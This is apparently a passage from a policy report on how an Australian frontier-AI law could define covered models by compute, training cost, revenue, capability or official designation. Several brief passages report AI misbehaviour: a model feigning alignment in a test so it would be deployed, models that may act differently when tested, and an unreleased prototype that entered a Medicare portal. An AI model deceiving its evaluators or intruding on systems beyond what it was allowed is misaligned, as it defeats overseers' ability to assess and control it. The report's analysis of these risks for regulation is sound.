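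Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The latest actual count, by Epoch AI, includes models only up to mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The 33 models come from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, and three of the models generate video. A line at 10^25 would therefore have covered more than the few leading laboratories even in 2025.

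Outsiders can only roughly estimate most models' training compute, because developers publish so little about it. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When it has no other evidence, Epoch estimates compute from a model's test scores. In tests on models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

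There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the parameters private. An Australian regulator could demand the figures once it had the power. But if Parliament debates the bill in early 2027 with only public information, it will have to choose a threshold without knowing which current models it would cover.

### Getting the same ability from less compute

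As training methods improve, models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A 2029 model below the EU's lower line could therefore be as capable as a 2026 model just above California's.

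Hooker, who ran a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, collected examples of small models beating large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many parameters. She attributed such results to better data and training techniques. The difference in training compute was smaller than the difference in parameters, however. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's figure for the small Llama is 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much. That is still a large reduction for the seven months between the two releases. But both models were well below every general legal line, so the example doesn't show that a small model can match a frontier one.

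Heim and Koessler think that improving methods could justify either lowering or raising the line. A lower line would keep covering models of the same ability. But better methods and cheaper chips also let start-ups and universities train such models, so a law aimed at a few rich companies would then reach many poorer organisations. The danger from a given ability can also change. If banks and electricity companies learn to repair software flaws within hours, a model that finds those flaws becomes less of a threat.

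Developers can also spend compute after pre-training, the first long run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 per cent. That was reasonable in mid-2024. A few months later OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably used less training compute in total, because OpenAI concentrated on this later training and applied it to a smaller model. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, but the case suggests that a rule counting only pre-training would now miss a good deal of the compute used in training.

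A threshold based on training compute also misses capability gained by running a finished model for longer, which is called inference scaling. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough rule that each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Under this rule, giving a model 10,000 times the usual compute to work on a problem, which is four tenfold increases, is equivalent to about 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27, although its training compute would still be a tenth of the EU's threshold.

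In practice a model often stops improving long before it has used 10,000 times the compute. Ord notes that getting past such plateaus takes substantial research, but that laboratories were doing it quickly, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is often like this because an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in worked, so the loophole may be widest for the ability that most worried Australian ministers.

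Parliament could also try to count the compute used to run a model. Simplythought, whose 2024 submission wanted a law on frontier models alone, suggested a limit of about 10^26 FLOP for training and use combined. If that means all use by all customers, the limit would work poorly, because a model could cross it just by being popular. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the model with 49 billion active parameters would use 10^26 FLOP after about a thousand trillion tokens, which a very popular chatbot could process in months. If the limit applies to each task instead, the law would cover the same model for one customer but not another. Ord objects that a threshold of this kind would depend partly on how people use a model, which brings back the problem that regulating models was supposed to avoid.

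His own tentative fix is to cover models above 10^26, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This is more practical, but most leading developers now train their models that way, so the lower figure would in effect become the threshold.

Distillation is another way to get more ability out of less training. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce text or answers, then trains a smaller "student" on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways to keep a model of comparable ability below a threshold. Whether the student stays below depends largely on which compute the law counts. A recital to the EU's Act suggests including the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP.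 If a teacher with 500 billion active parameters wrote all of those tokens, that would add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student over the EU threshold. If the teacher wrote only a tenth of them, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the student would stay under it. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU can still catch a capable student by other means, such as benchmarks.

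### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this criticism. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what it can do, which correlates with how dangerous it is, but none of these links is reliable. They therefore want to use compute only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the line would notify the regulator and test the model. The safeguards it needs would depend on the test results, and the developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues against using a compute line to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

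This is a good answer to the complaint that compute lines cover harmless models. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer loses some time and money on testing. The filter works less well for dangerous models below the line, because nobody has to look closely at them. The objections about efficiency, inference and distillation all concern such models. Specialised biological models can also be dangerous below the line, since they generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. That is why Biden's order had a separate line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

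Supporters reply that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but a compute threshold only has to be low enough to include the leading models. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, and GPT-5 used somewhat less, a threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered both models, while 10^26 might have missed both. GPT-5 is also one of the models that prompted the 2025 warnings about biological and chemical threats. This is a reason to prefer the lower threshold in a law that relied on compute alone, even though it would cover about three times as many models by the end of 2026 on Kumar and Manning's middle estimates.

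If the compute threshold serves as a filter, Parliament should also limit which duties it attaches to the threshold. Independent evaluation and incident reporting are suitable, as are security controls that a developer can relax after good test results. If the Government later adds a power to block a release, its use should depend on the test results. There is still some risk that the threshold will be used more widely than Parliament intends. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no statute requires it.

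### A line that moves with the largest model

Some critics of fixed thresholds would let the line move automatically. Hooker proposed setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends considering dynamic thresholds. But a percentile covers the same share of models however dangerous they are.

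Simplythought preferred a threshold that moves with the largest current models. Developers would have to disclose training runs "within two orders of magnitude" of those models, meaning at least a hundredth of their compute. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24, half the EU's figure and about a quarter of the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch estimates for the original GPT-4. Developers would then have to disclose training runs much smaller than GPT-4's, even though Simplythought describes GPT-4 in the same submission as no riskier than ordinary software and wants no significant guardrails on models like it.

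Efficiency gains partly justify the rule. If the threefold rate held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2026, a new model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would match one that took about 2.3 × 10^26 with the older methods, or 11 times GPT-4's compute. Such a model might well warrant scrutiny. But the rule would cover it only by luck, because the factor of 100 is unrelated to how quickly methods improve.

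The number of models is also a problem. Kumar and Manning tested sliding lines at up to one and a half orders of magnitude below the largest model, not two. They expected the number of new models above the line to stay fairly steady from 2025 to 2028:

- 6 to 8 a year within half an order of magnitude (about a third of the leader's compute)
- 14 to 16 a year within one order of magnitude
- 20 to 24 a year within one and a half.

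Simplythought's wider line would cover more than that, and probably many more than the data show, because Epoch's database misses a larger share of models further from the frontier. A line at a tenth of the leading model's training compute would be easier for a small regulator to manage.

The main attraction of a sliding line is a steady workload, but models with dangerous abilities would fall outside the law as the line rises and the compute needed to train them falls. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a line that starts at 5 × 10^24 will reach 3.2 × 10^26 after three years, while the compute needed for any given ability will have fallen by a factor of about 27. Simplythought's extra rule, which would keep anything above the weakest high-risk system inside the law, would slow their exit but give up the steady workload.

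A developer also needs to know where the line is, but the compute used to train the leading model is usually a competitor's secret. One company could even raise the line for everyone else with a single enormous training run. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could reset the line every three months, based on the largest model at the time, and hold it fixed in between. The regulator could then publish a definite figure, which is more or less a fixed line with frequent updates.

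### Changing the number in Australian law

Any compute threshold that Parliament chooses will need revision, probably often. Heim and Koessler thought officials should review the American threshold at least every couple of months. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself and must do so when changes in technology make it necessary. California's technology department advises the legislature each year on the law's definitions, but the legislature must pass any amendment.

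The Australian Government has not said who would do this work. If the Act set the compute threshold, only Parliament could change it, unless the Act allowed ministers to override it by regulation. The Senate committee that scrutinises bills tends to object to such powers. It would be simpler to set the threshold in regulations or ministerial rules, although the committee also dislikes bills that leave important matters to be settled later. Parliament could meet some of that concern by stating the threshold's purpose in the Act and requiring the minister to seek the Australian AI Safety Institute's advice before changing it.

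The Governor-General makes regulations on ministers' advice, while a minister or the new regulator could make other rules if the Act gave them the power. Under the Legislation Act 2003, a new figure could take effect the day after it was registered. It would go before both houses within six sitting days, and members would normally have another 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it. Either house could disallow the figure, and the Government does not have a majority in the Senate. Because sitting days are spread out over the year, a developer might have to comply for several months before knowing whether the figure would remain in force.

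Australia could also follow a foreign threshold. But an Australian regulation can't normally adopt a foreign figure as it changes over time unless the Act says so. Otherwise, a regulation that copied the EU's 10^25 would stay at 10^25 even if the Commission later changed its threshold.

Lowering the compute threshold would bring in models that people already use. When the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the EU gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Australia would need a grace period too, but two years is a long time to wait if it lowers the threshold because smaller models have become dangerous.

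## Drawing the line by training cost or revenue

A monetary threshold can be based on what a model cost to train or on what its developer earns. Training cost is another attempt to measure the model, while revenue measures the company and mostly indicates whether it can afford to comply. A company can meet one threshold but not the other, though people often treat the two as the same because the best-known developers are rich and their models are expensive. A start-up can spend US$300 million of its investors' money on a model before it has sold anything, and a software company with billions in sales can train a small model for US$5 million. Piper Alderman's list of possible tests for Australia includes revenue but not training cost.

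### Training cost in SB 1047

The best-known threshold based on training cost, in California's SB 1047, never took effect. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of very expensive models to test them, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut them down. It covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than US$100 million, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than US$10 million.

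An early version of the bill, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, set the line at 10^26 operations and had no dollar figure. The dollar figure helped supporters answer complaints from start-ups. In their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they promised that only "an extremely small set of AI developers" would have to comply and that most start-ups would have few or no new duties.

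Simplythought praised California's SB 1047 and suggested a similar cost threshold of about US$100 million. Its proposal would cover a model that met either that threshold or a sliding compute threshold. SB 1047 covers far fewer models because a model must meet both a cost and a compute threshold.

### What counts as training cost

Simplythought did not say what the US$100 million should include, and "training cost" has no standard meaning. It could include what a developer spends on renting or buying chips, and on electricity, staff, data, experiments and abandoned training runs.

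A model's cost can depend heavily on the accounting rule. In an invented example, a laboratory trains a model for nine weeks on 20,000 chips that it owns, using about 30 million chip-hours. Earlier runs that it abandoned used another 12 million. Each chip costs the laboratory US$1.20 an hour to own and run, while cloud companies rent out the same chip for US$2.50 an hour. The laboratory paid US$700 million for the chips, and spent US$60 million on staff and US$25 million on data for this model.

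| What the law counts | Training cost | Above US$100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, at the laboratory's own cost | US$36 million | No |
| Final run, at cloud prices | US$75 million | No |
| Final and abandoned runs, at cloud prices | US$105 million | Yes |
| All runs at cloud prices, plus staff and data | US$190 million | Yes |
| Purchase price of the chips | US$700 million | Yes |

SB 1047 counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices, which sensibly treats a company that owns its chips the same as a rival that rents them. But the definition did not specify whether abandoned runs counted, and it relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment. The laboratory in the example would presumably have left those runs out and stayed US$25 million below the threshold. New York's first version of a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education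 act* (2025), favoured developers by excluding abandoned runs and counting only "the final training run".

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for a wider count. It warns that developers could game a threshold by leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation. It would also count the work of preparing data and running the teacher models used in distillation. A wider count better reflects the effort that went into a model, but it creates disputes about which experiments belonged to which model, since a laboratory may use one experiment's results in several products.

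Both bills used cloud prices at the start of training, so a developer could work out whether its model would be covered before it committed to the training run. Coverage would still depend partly on chip rental prices. If the laboratory had started when chips rented for US$3.50 an hour, its final run alone would have cost US$105 million.

SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar figures each year in line with Californian consumer prices. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold. Consumer prices are a poor guide to the price of computing. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper each year while consumer prices rose by 3 per cent, the threshold amount would buy about 3.2 times as much compute after three years. Developers could train much larger models without reaching the threshold, and better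 methods would make those models even more capable.

New York's first version set a lower threshold for distillation, so that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the compute for it cost more than US$5 million. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than US$100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A small company could therefore have distilled somebody else's frontier model for US$6 million and had no duties.

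New York dropped the cost test before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the final version adopted California's definition of covered models. Because New York made the change to match California, we can learn little from it about whether a cost test would have worked.

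### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. It also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. The second objection resembles the Australian case for classifying AI by use.

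The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that regulating use instead would mean letting companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then telling people what they may do with them, with no way to enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems themselves.

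Newsom's point about smaller models has held up fairly well, because researchers soon reproduced many of Mythos's techniques with inexpensive open-weight models. But dangerous small models do not make large ones safer. Their risks are a good reason to add other rules, or to avoid promising the public too much, but do little to justify having no duties for the most expensive models.

Newsom seems to have accepted something like this. Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which still starts with the largest models. The Act includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may be needed then. It also places lighter duties on developers, so an imprecise line does less damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the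 bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with a light-touch focus on transparency.

### The revenue tests in three American states

SB 53 replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the company's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer by training compute, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than US$500 million in the preceding calendar year.

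New York and Illinois use the same amount and the same rule on affiliates. New York's test is in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. For Illinois, the fullest text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May before the bill became law. Two law firms' notes, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, confirm that the final Act kept the revenue test. The table gives the main duties, using the May text for Illinois.

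| Law | All frontier developers | Only developers above US$500 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish basic facts about each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish the same basic facts, and report incidents within 72 hours | California's extra duties, plus filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs |
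| Illinois SB 315 | Publish the same basic facts, and report incidents within 72 hours | New York's extra duties, plus an independent audit every year |

Revenue also determines who can be fined for failing to report an incident. All three texts impose that civil penalty only on large frontier developers. A laboratory with revenue of US$400 million must report a critical safety incident, but these provisions set no fine if it doesn't. Even for large developers, the maximum fine is modest, at US$1 million per violation in California and US$3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

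An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a company can't get below the revenue line by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. All the group's revenue seems to count, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. If an oil company trained a model above the compute line, its oil sales would make it a large frontier developer. That is odd if the test is meant to measure danger, but reasonable if it is meant to measure who can pay for an audit. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so a small laboratory could have a very rich minority shareholder and still fall below the revenue line.

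Using the previous calendar year's revenue gives companies certainty, but it can be slow to catch fast-growing ones. A start-up that earned US$400 million in 2026 and US$3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028. By then it might have released several generations of models.

Under SB 53, the officials who review California's definitions each year should favour simple tests that a company can apply before it trains a model and that outsiders can verify. Revenue meets all three criteria well, particularly for listed companies with audited accounts. A company can estimate training cost reasonably well in advance, but the calculation is not simple, and outsiders would need the laboratory's internal records to check it.

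### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. The main attraction is that much of what a frontier law tries to control is a company's conduct, such as how it protects its models' parameters, who watches an agent in training, and how quickly it tells an outsider about an intrusion. Those decisions usually apply to many models at once. In the Medicare case, duties on OpenAI as a company could have applied without anyone working out whether the prototype counted as a new model or had crossed a compute threshold.

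A company-based threshold is also harder to avoid by technical means. A developer can get under a compute threshold by distilling a model or letting it reason for longer, but neither changes the developer's revenue. A company-based threshold would also leave start-ups and universities free to experiment, and it would fit the Australian ministers' wording, which announced duties for "frontier AI companies".

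But a revenue threshold alone would cover companies such as supermarket chains, which can earn more than US$500 million, and nobody proposes independent evaluations of their chatbots. The law also needs a test to identify companies that train advanced models. The three American states use training compute, and their safety frameworks apply only to the developer's frontier models. They have not gone as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because a company must still train a large enough model before the law applies to it.

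The more serious weakness of a revenue threshold is that it misses a laboratory with plenty of money and no sales. Suppose investors put US$3 billion into a company that plans to sell nothing until it has built a system more capable than people. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the company could train one of the most powerful models in the world without becoming a large frontier developer. In the three states it would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. It would also have no customers to notice problems, and most of its risk would come from unreleased models like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

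A state-backed laboratory could escape too, because government grants may not count as gross revenue, which these laws don't define. In New York and Illinois, a developer must also be a "person", defined as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental body. A government department that trained a model would therefore be outside both laws, while a state-owned company could probably argue that it was covered or that it wasn't. California's Act has no such definition.

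Parliament could deal with these laboratories by counting what a company spends on developing AI as well as what it earns. New York's abandoned definition of a large developer used a spending test like this, adding up a company's compute spending across all its frontier models. A company-wide total avoids the argument about which experiment belonged to which model, but someone would still have to decide which staff and chips count as AI development. The test would also cover a laboratory funded entirely by investors or a foreign government. Whether Australia could enforce the rule is a separate problem.

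### A revenue line in Australian law

Parliament would first have to choose between a company's worldwide revenue and its Australian revenue. Worldwide revenue better indicates whether a company can afford an audit or a round-the-clock incident team. Australian revenue measures how much business the company does here, which has little to do with the danger its models pose. The June intrusion did not involve an Australian customer. A developer with US$2 billion in worldwide sales might earn only A$20 million in Australia and still train a model that could attack an Australian electricity network.

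Australian revenue is also harder to trace. A bank in Sydney might use an American developer's model through another company's cloud service, under a contract with an office in Singapore. The statute would have to specify whether the developer's Australian revenue included all of the bank's payment, only the share the cloud company passed on, or none of it.

The best-known recent precedent, the News Bargaining Incentive, uses Australian revenue. The Government announced it in December 2024 as a charge on large social media and search platforms, which they could offset by paying news publishers. It proposed to cover platforms with more than A$250 million in Australian revenue, whether or not they carried news. Treasury was still consulting on the design in late 2025, so there has been little or no time to see how the threshold works. Australian revenue suits that scheme because its purpose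 is to get money from platforms that earn a lot in Australia. A safety law has a different purpose, and the same threshold could exempt a frontier developer that sells mainly to other countries.

Existing Australian laws offer closer models. The Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires large businesses to publish a yearly statement about the risk of forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The threshold is A$100 million in consolidated revenue, and a foreign company that carries on business in Australia counts its worldwide revenue. The Act counts the revenue of companies that a business controls but not of its parent, so it would miss a laboratory that earns less than the threshold but has a wealthy parent. Tax law is closer to the American rule on affiliates, because it treats a company as a "significant global entity" if its worldwide group has annual income of at least A$1 billion.

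Australian laws normally state amounts in Australian dollars, but most frontier developers keep their accounts in US dollars. At an exchange rate of 65 US cents, US$500 million is about A$770 million, and at 75 cents it is about A$670 million. If Parliament set the threshold at A$700 million, a developer earning US$480 million would be above it at the first rate and below it at the second, with no change in its business. The law could reduce this problem by using the average exchange rate over the company's last accounting year. It could also state the threshold in US dollars, which would be unusual but would keep it consistent with the American states' laws.

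Indexation matters less for a revenue threshold than for a training-cost threshold. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not index their US$500 million revenue thresholds. With inflation at 3 per cent, that amount would be worth about US$370 million in today's money after ten years, so the laws would gradually apply to smaller companies. But developers' revenues can change far more than that in a single year. A regular review like California's would probably be more useful than an automatic adjustment.

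The Privacy Act offers a way to handle small companies that pose unusual risks. It exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, but a health service or a business that trades in personal information must comply whatever its turnover. An Australian frontier law could similarly use revenue to decide which developers must pay for audits and publish detailed frameworks, while requiring every developer above the compute line to report serious incidents. Unlike the American state laws, it could also penalise a small developer that failed to report one.

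## Drawing the line by capability or by official designation

Compute, cost and revenue are proxies for what a model can do, which is lawmakers' real concern. The Government describes frontier AI by capability alone, as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". An Associated Press report on Boston 25 News treats this description as a definition. It is adequate for a media release, but a developer could not use it to tell whether the law applied.

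### Why the description cannot be the legal test

Among twenty leading models, "the most sophisticated" could mean the best three or the best fifteen, and the ranking depends on the subject, since one model may be better at hacking and another at biology. "Current" is also unclear, because if a case reached court three years after an incident, the judge would need to know whether to compare the model with its rivals at the time of its training, its release or the incident.

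Other federal descriptions have the same gap. The Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for government agencies, calls frontier AI "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". In May, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) used similar words to summarise the views of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) in *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Guidance for boards that the two bodies published in August, as AICD (2026) describes it, comes closer to a test because it lists sophisticated reasoning, coding and autonomous problem-solving as traits. These traits are measurable, but the description doesn't say how strong a model must be in each, and many ordinary models can write code. All these documents warn about cyber attacks, so they didn't need a precise definition.

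According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the Government defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. Uncertainty about which models qualify therefore makes it unclear which companies have the duties.

Like a sliding compute line, a relative definition stops covering models that are still dangerous. A model that can help an amateur break into a company's network in March can still do so in December, even if ten newer models are better at it. In its guidance of 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that most individuals probably could not afford the computing power to run a frontier-level system, but that this was changing rapidly. More people could therefore misuse the March model after the law stopped covering it, although its potential victims might have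 fixed some of their software by then.

Parliament could keep the Government's phrase to state the law's purpose and define the covered models another way. Ministers have said little about how to define them. iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* reports that Andrew Charlton's October speech on AI standards set no requirements for particular classes of model. Piper Alderman's summary of the Joint Select Committee's final report also mentions no definition.

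### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of its size or who made it. Lawmakers have to choose which danger to test for, which test to use, what score brings a model under the law, and who runs the test and when, and each choice changes which models the law covers.

A legal test of hacking ability could measure whether a model can find software flaws or whether it can exploit them. In its first notice on Claude Mythos, on 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed Anthropic's claim that the model had found flaws that survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. In some cases this led to sophisticated exploits, which are programs or methods that use a flaw to attack a system. A test of finding flaws might cover many models, including cheap open-weight ones. A test that required a complete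 intrusion without human help, as in UK AISI's simulated network attack, would have covered far fewer models in April.

The choice of pass mark depends partly on probability, because an attacker can try more than once. If the pass mark were 50 per cent, the law would not cover a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, yet an attacker who made ten independent attempts with it would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. The real figure would probably be lower, because failed attempts may alert the defenders. Evaluators also need enough runs to estimate the success rate. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a hundred straight failures, that upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

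Developers already use thresholds of this kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. Lawmakers could borrow from these definitions, but OpenAI wrote the levels, decides whether a model has reached them and can change them. A statute would need to set the same levels for every company.

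Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers a model when evidence of its abilities is unclear. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. An Australian law that covered only models with a proven dangerous ability would be weaker than OpenAI's own practice. A law that covered any model evaluators could not rule out as dangerous would be safer but would cover more harmless models, particularly in biology, where nobody can run the full experiment.

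Simplythought suggested benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) for self-improvement, deception and exfiltration, which is when a model copies itself or its data out of the developer's control. These dangers come from the model itself rather than from a criminal using it, so the benchmarks are more relevant to what happened with the Medicare statistics portal than a test of biological knowledge would be.

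The Australian AI Safety Institute is the obvious body to run the tests, since the Government wants it to make the independent assessments. Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the law to set "clear capability requirements" for testers. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan. One answer is to share the work with Britain. Ayres and Charlton, in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, announced an agreement for closer cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Australia could accept British results for the expensive tests and run its own where it had a particular concern, such as old government websites.

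### Where capability tests go wrong

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it. In its July update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate gives examples that a regulator could use, including one from Cisco that it describes as open-source and able to work with any company's model. Testing every model in the same harness would make the comparison fair, but it would not show how dangerous a model could become in a better one. For a legal trigger, it makes more sense to use the best harness that attackers can readily get. As better harnesses became available, the same model could score below the threshold in March and above it in September, so evaluators would have to repeat the tests.

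A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it. Simplythought gave two examples from 2024. Claude 3 Opus, asked to find one odd sentence in a long text, commented that the sentence was so out of place that it suspected a test. OpenAI's o1-preview, given conflicting goals in a toy scenario, tried to appear aligned with its developer's wishes so that the developer would deploy it. Neither example shows a model deliberately failing a test of dangerous ability, and both models are old. But a model that can tell a test from real work could behave differently in each. The developer also has a motive to get a low score, because the score would decide whether it had legal duties. Evaluators would need more access than a customer gets, so that they could see the model's internal records and train it further to check for hidden abilities.

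Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When researchers released GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39 per cent of them correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored human experts on the hardest part of the set. This is less of a problem for a legal trigger than for a ranking. If the pass mark measures a real danger, the law should cover every new model that passes, even if they all do. But a test becomes inadequate when its score stops measuring the danger, for example because the questions have leaked into the training data, or when the law has a stricter tier and most models already score close to full marks. The minister or regulator would need the power to replace a test, preferably before developers had spent a year preparing for it.

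Under a capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, a developer can't know whether the law applies until it has trained something to test. Evaluators can test the model at intervals during training, but a dangerous ability may appear between tests, and the 2024 proposals paper warned that it was difficult to predict when unintended capabilities would emerge. If the duty to monitor a model began only when it crossed the threshold, a prototype could break into a website before anyone had to monitor it.

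### Designating a model or company

Under designation, an official decides that a named company or model falls under the rules. The official can weigh evidence that no formula would combine, and can add a model that a formula missed.

The European Union uses both methods. Its AI Act formally tests for capability, with compute as a shortcut. Under the text set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the authorities assess with benchmarks and other suitable tools. Alternatively, the European Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

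The Act lists what the Commission must consider. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of compute, or stand-ins for it such as training cost, time or energy. It then covers benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use, and reach. A model's reach is presumed to give it a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach is useful for finding a model whose faults would spread widely but less useful for finding one that can attack a power grid, so an Australian list for a security law could leave it out or give it little weight.

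A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can object immediately, but one whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* adds that the request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the Commission got the original facts wrong would therefore need to go to court. Six months is also a large part of the time a leading model stays competitive, so a mistaken designation could last for most of the model's useful life.

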